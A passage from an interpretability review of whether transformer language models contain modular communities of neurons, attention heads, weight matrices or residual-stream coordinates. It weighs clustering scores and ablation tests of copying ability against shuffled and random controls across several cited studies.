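A neuron in the ninth layer can therefore respond to a neuron in the second, although no single weight joins them. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 623 million pairs in different layers, whereas the Berkeley MLPs had fewer than 400,000 weights. One could use the 768 stream coordinates as nodes instead, but nearly all communication would pass through these hubs. Components can also use directions in the stream that don't line up with any coordinate, as in the rotated six-neuron network. Attention adds another difficulty because the tokens a head draws on change with the text, even though its weights are fixed.

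Published studies have used attention heads, neurons, residual stream coordinates and whole weight matrices as nodes. The edges between nodes come from weights, correlated activations or the effects of pruning.

### The original test on transformer weights

No published study appears to have compared the n-cut of a language model's weights with that of shuffled copies. Golechha and colleagues found "enmeshed" clusters in Pythia-70m, but compared them only with random groupings.

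The closest match to a language model is DeiT-III, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, which Zhang (2026) studied in *Sparse but Not Simpler*. Zhang avoided the problem of attention by giving each MLP block its own graph, whose nodes are the block's inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. Each edge is weighted by the absolute value of the corresponding network weight, as in the Berkeley work. The controls are shuffled copies of each weight matrix.

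The unpruned model's n-cut was 0.27 lower than that of its shuffled copies. The gap grew to 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights and to 1.03 after pruning 90%. When the shuffles of the 70% model kept the zeros in place, the gap was only 0.33, so most of the increase in clustering after pruning came from which weights were missing. The Berkeley MLPs with dropout showed the same pattern. But these graphs leave out attention and every link between blocks, so they can't show whether the whole model has clusters.

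Zhang also tested whether the pruned models computed their answers more simply. For each of 100 classes, Zhang used an optimization procedure to search for a circuit, a small set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about that class while every other node stayed at its average activation. Circuits in the unpruned model contained 15.0% of the nodes on average. In the pruned models they were slightly larger, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, and circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much. The circuits seem to capture what each class depends on, because in a model pruned without retraining, restoring the weights removed from a class's circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid much less of it.

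Making the weights more clustered therefore didn't make the computation simpler or more separate. Sparsity may have a larger effect when it is present throughout training. Zhang cites small language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. Their circuits for simple tasks had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of ordinary models.

### Communities of attention heads

Wang built a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads from weights alone. Let $W$ be the matrix that determines what an earlier head adds to the stream, and $R$ the matrix through which a later head reads it. The strength of the connection is

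$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ is high when the later head reads the same directions that the earlier one writes. Rotating a head's internal coordinates doesn't change it, so the measure avoids part of the problem with treating single neurons as units. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average $1/768$.

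Each pair of heads has three possible connections, because an earlier head can affect what a later one searches for, which tokens match the search, or what it copies from them. That gives 28,512 candidates. Almost half are well above the chance level, too many for a useful graph, so Wang compared each one with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. Wang kept the 1,051 that stood out as edges, using a rule meant to keep false positives to about 5%. Two heads are linked if they have at least one edge, and the link's weight is the number of edges between them.

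The largest connected part of the graph has 133 heads and 717 links. Wang divided it with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest modularity score $Q$. It found five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a $Q$ of 0.283. Each community spans at least eight of the 12 layers, so these are not the bands of neighbouring layers that can give a deep network a low n-cut. Soligo and colleagues had trouble with this kind of algorithm in MLPs, but the problem should be smaller here because a head can link to any later layer.

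The $Q$ of 0.283 is weak evidence of communities. It is just below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan considered typical of real community structure. A random graph with 133 nodes and 717 equal links would have a best $Q$ of about 0.27 to 0.28, according to standard formulas. This comparison is rough, because the real links have different weights and some heads have far more links than others. A better control would rewire the graph at random while keeping each head's number of links and the distances between layers, but Wang reports no such comparison. The same caution applies to *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which reports that positive modularity appears during training in the weights of a language model with an unusual, transformer-like design.

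The stability of the communities is better evidence, because random graphs usually have many different divisions with similar scores. Wang ran Louvain with ten random seeds. Nine runs gave five communities and one gave six, with $Q$ between 0.264 and 0.285. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.84 between the first division and the others, with a minimum of 0.67.

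The communities also match earlier findings about the model. When a passage repeats, induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. GPT-2's five main induction heads were in the same community in all ten runs. In the first division, five randomly chosen heads would share a community about once in 440 tries. Two of the three name-mover heads, which help the model complete a sentence with the right person's name, were also always in the induction heads' community.

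### Removing a community of heads

Wang tested the 30-head community by replacing each head's output with that head's average output. The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy predicts the second block much better than the first, so the difference in loss measures its copying ability. Replacing the community's outputs eliminated 94.7% of this difference. Doing the same to five random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the community, eliminated a median of 1.9%.

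This comparison is biased in the community's favor, because Wang chose the community for containing the induction heads. Removing those five heads alone destroyed 60.8%, so removing almost any set that included them would do serious damage. The other 25 members are a fairer test of where the algorithm drew the boundary. Removing only them destroyed 72.9%, against 2.8% for matched random sets. Removing one of the 25, a head that tracks the previous token, destroyed only 1.9%. Removing the other 24 destroyed 13.5%, which is less than one of their random control sets did. The large effect, which removing single heads would have missed, appears only when all 25 are missing. This suggests that they back each other up.

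Wang repeated the experiment on five other models, with new random controls:

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying lost | Lost with random heads in the same layers | Lost with random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
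| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block.)

The evidence is strong for the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads was nearly as harmful as removing the community, so the result is weak evidence, as Wang acknowledges. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains 43% of the model's heads, and half of the heads in its layer-matched controls came from the community itself. The other control shows a clear difference, but the community is too large to be considered a specialized part.

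Wang tested only one community in each model, and only for copying. In GPT-2 small, removing the community also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, though this effect was much smaller than the effect on copying. Nobody has checked whether the other four communities do separate jobs, so no double dissociation has been shown. The random heads also didn't match the community in how strongly they connect to the rest of the model. The Berkeley lesions had the same weakness.

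Neurons played a smaller and more diffuse part in copying. Wang ranked them by how strongly they connect to the induction heads. Removing the top 100 destroyed less than 1% of GPT-2 small's copying ability, but removing the top 1,000 destroyed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. This result supports the connection measure, but it is not evidence about neuron clusters because Wang didn't divide the neurons into communities.

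Activations can also define communities of heads. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tended to be active together, then tested each group's function by removing it and comparing the damage with that from removing matched random heads. The groups passed this test in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. They failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The grouping in OLMoE was statistically real, at 3.05 standard deviations better than random groupings, yet removing the group improved the model's predictions.

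### Weight matrices and cognitive skills

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used much larger nodes. Their "modules" are whole weight matrices, seven in each layer, in three Llama-family models with about 7 billion parameters each. They derived the edges from the effects of pruning.

They began with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT list the skills, such as planning or working memory, that each question requires. For each set, they then pruned the model's least important weights, as estimated from that set. A module counted as important for a set if it kept a large share of its weights and the model's accuracy changed little. The link between modules $k$ and $l$ is

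$$P_{kl} = \sum_i B_{ik}B_{il}, \qquad B_{ik} = \sum_j S_{ij}M_{jk}$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the number of questions in set $j$ that need skill $i$, and $M_{jk}$ is the importance of module $k$ for set $j$. Two modules have a strong link if they matter for questions that need the same skills. A similar formula links skills that rely on the same modules.

The resulting groups of skills did not match the broad categories that psychologists use, such as memory, executive function and language. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, no better than chance, for all three models at every level of pruning. Communities of modules did differ in their mix of skills, but some difference is to be expected because the links were based on those skills.

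To test whether the communities have separate functions, Bhandari and colleagues retrained one community at a time on questions that need its skills. This changed the community's weights more than other kinds of retraining did, but it didn't clearly improve accuracy more than retraining the same number of randomly chosen modules. Retraining every module worked best. The test is less direct than a lesion, because a module can be necessary for a skill without being the best place to improve it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that these communities are specialized parts.

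### Neurons for rare tokens

In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) looked for clusters among neurons that help with rare tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M. Liu replaced the output of each neuron in the last MLP layer with its average and measured how much the loss changed. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons affected the loss much more than the trend among the other neurons would predict. No such group stood out for common tokens.

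Liu then built graphs of these neurons, with edges based on how their activations correlate across 1,000 passages, and divided the graphs into clusters with the Louvain algorithm. As a control, Liu used 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. In Pythia, the modularity scores were 0.03 and 0.05 for two groups of rare-token neurons, compared with 0.04 for random neurons. In GPT-2 XL, they were 0.07 and 0.11, compared with 0.09. None of the differences was significant, and spectral clustering gave the same result. Liu concluded that the neurons are spread out and don't form modules.

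The test doesn't quite support that conclusion. Each graph contained only the neurons in one group, so a high score would mean that the group splits into smaller communities. If all the rare-token neurons formed a single tight cluster, the score would be low. Finding such a cluster would require putting the whole layer in the graph, or checking whether rare-token neurons correlate with each other more than random neurons do.

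The interventions in the study didn't test clusters either. The study removed single neurons to find the important ones. It also removed attention heads, which showed that the rare-token neurons don't depend on any one head. In Pythia, removing the most influential head reduced these neurons' activity by 7.8%, removing a random head reduced it by 7.1%, and removing all the heads in a layer reduced it by 42%. Liu describes the findings as correlational.

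### Communities in the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the coordinates of the residual stream as nodes. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through each model and linked each coordinate to the 20 others whose activations correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. Community detection found 6 to 87 communities per layer.

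To see whether the communities matter to the computation, they calculated each layer's Jacobian, a matrix that shows how a small change in each incoming coordinate affects each outgoing one. If coordinates in a community tend to have similar effects, averaging the matrix over communities should preserve more of it than averaging over random groups of the same sizes. It did, but it also did in all 32 layers of OLMo before any training, by a median of 19.2 standard deviations, the largest effect in the study. The communities therefore match the computation at least partly because of the architecture.

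Training did change how the model treats coordinates that bridge several communities. The participation coefficient measures bridging:

$$p_i = 1 - \sum_c \left(\frac{k_{ic}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

Here $k_i$ is the total strength of coordinate $i$'s links, and $k_{ic}$ is the part that goes to community $c$. A coordinate with all its links in one community scores 0, and one with links spread evenly over four communities scores 0.75. In untrained OLMo, changing bridging coordinates had no larger effect on a layer's output than changing other coordinates. A third of the way through training, it had a significantly larger effect in 14 of 32 layers, and by the end it did in 24. Llama showed the same effect in 16 layers. In Gemma it appeared in only 4 of 42 layers, and 13 showed the reverse.

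These measurements show sensitivity, but they don't establish what each community does. Fernando and Guitchounts altered the Jacobians mathematically to study how signals pass through the layers, but they didn't remove any community and test what the model could no longer do. They recommend that anyone who studies communities of correlated activations also test an untrained model as a baseline. The studies by Liu and by Bhandari and colleagues have no such baseline. Wang checked untrained models and found that all the couplings between heads were at chance level, so the architecture alone can't explain the strong links in the trained models.
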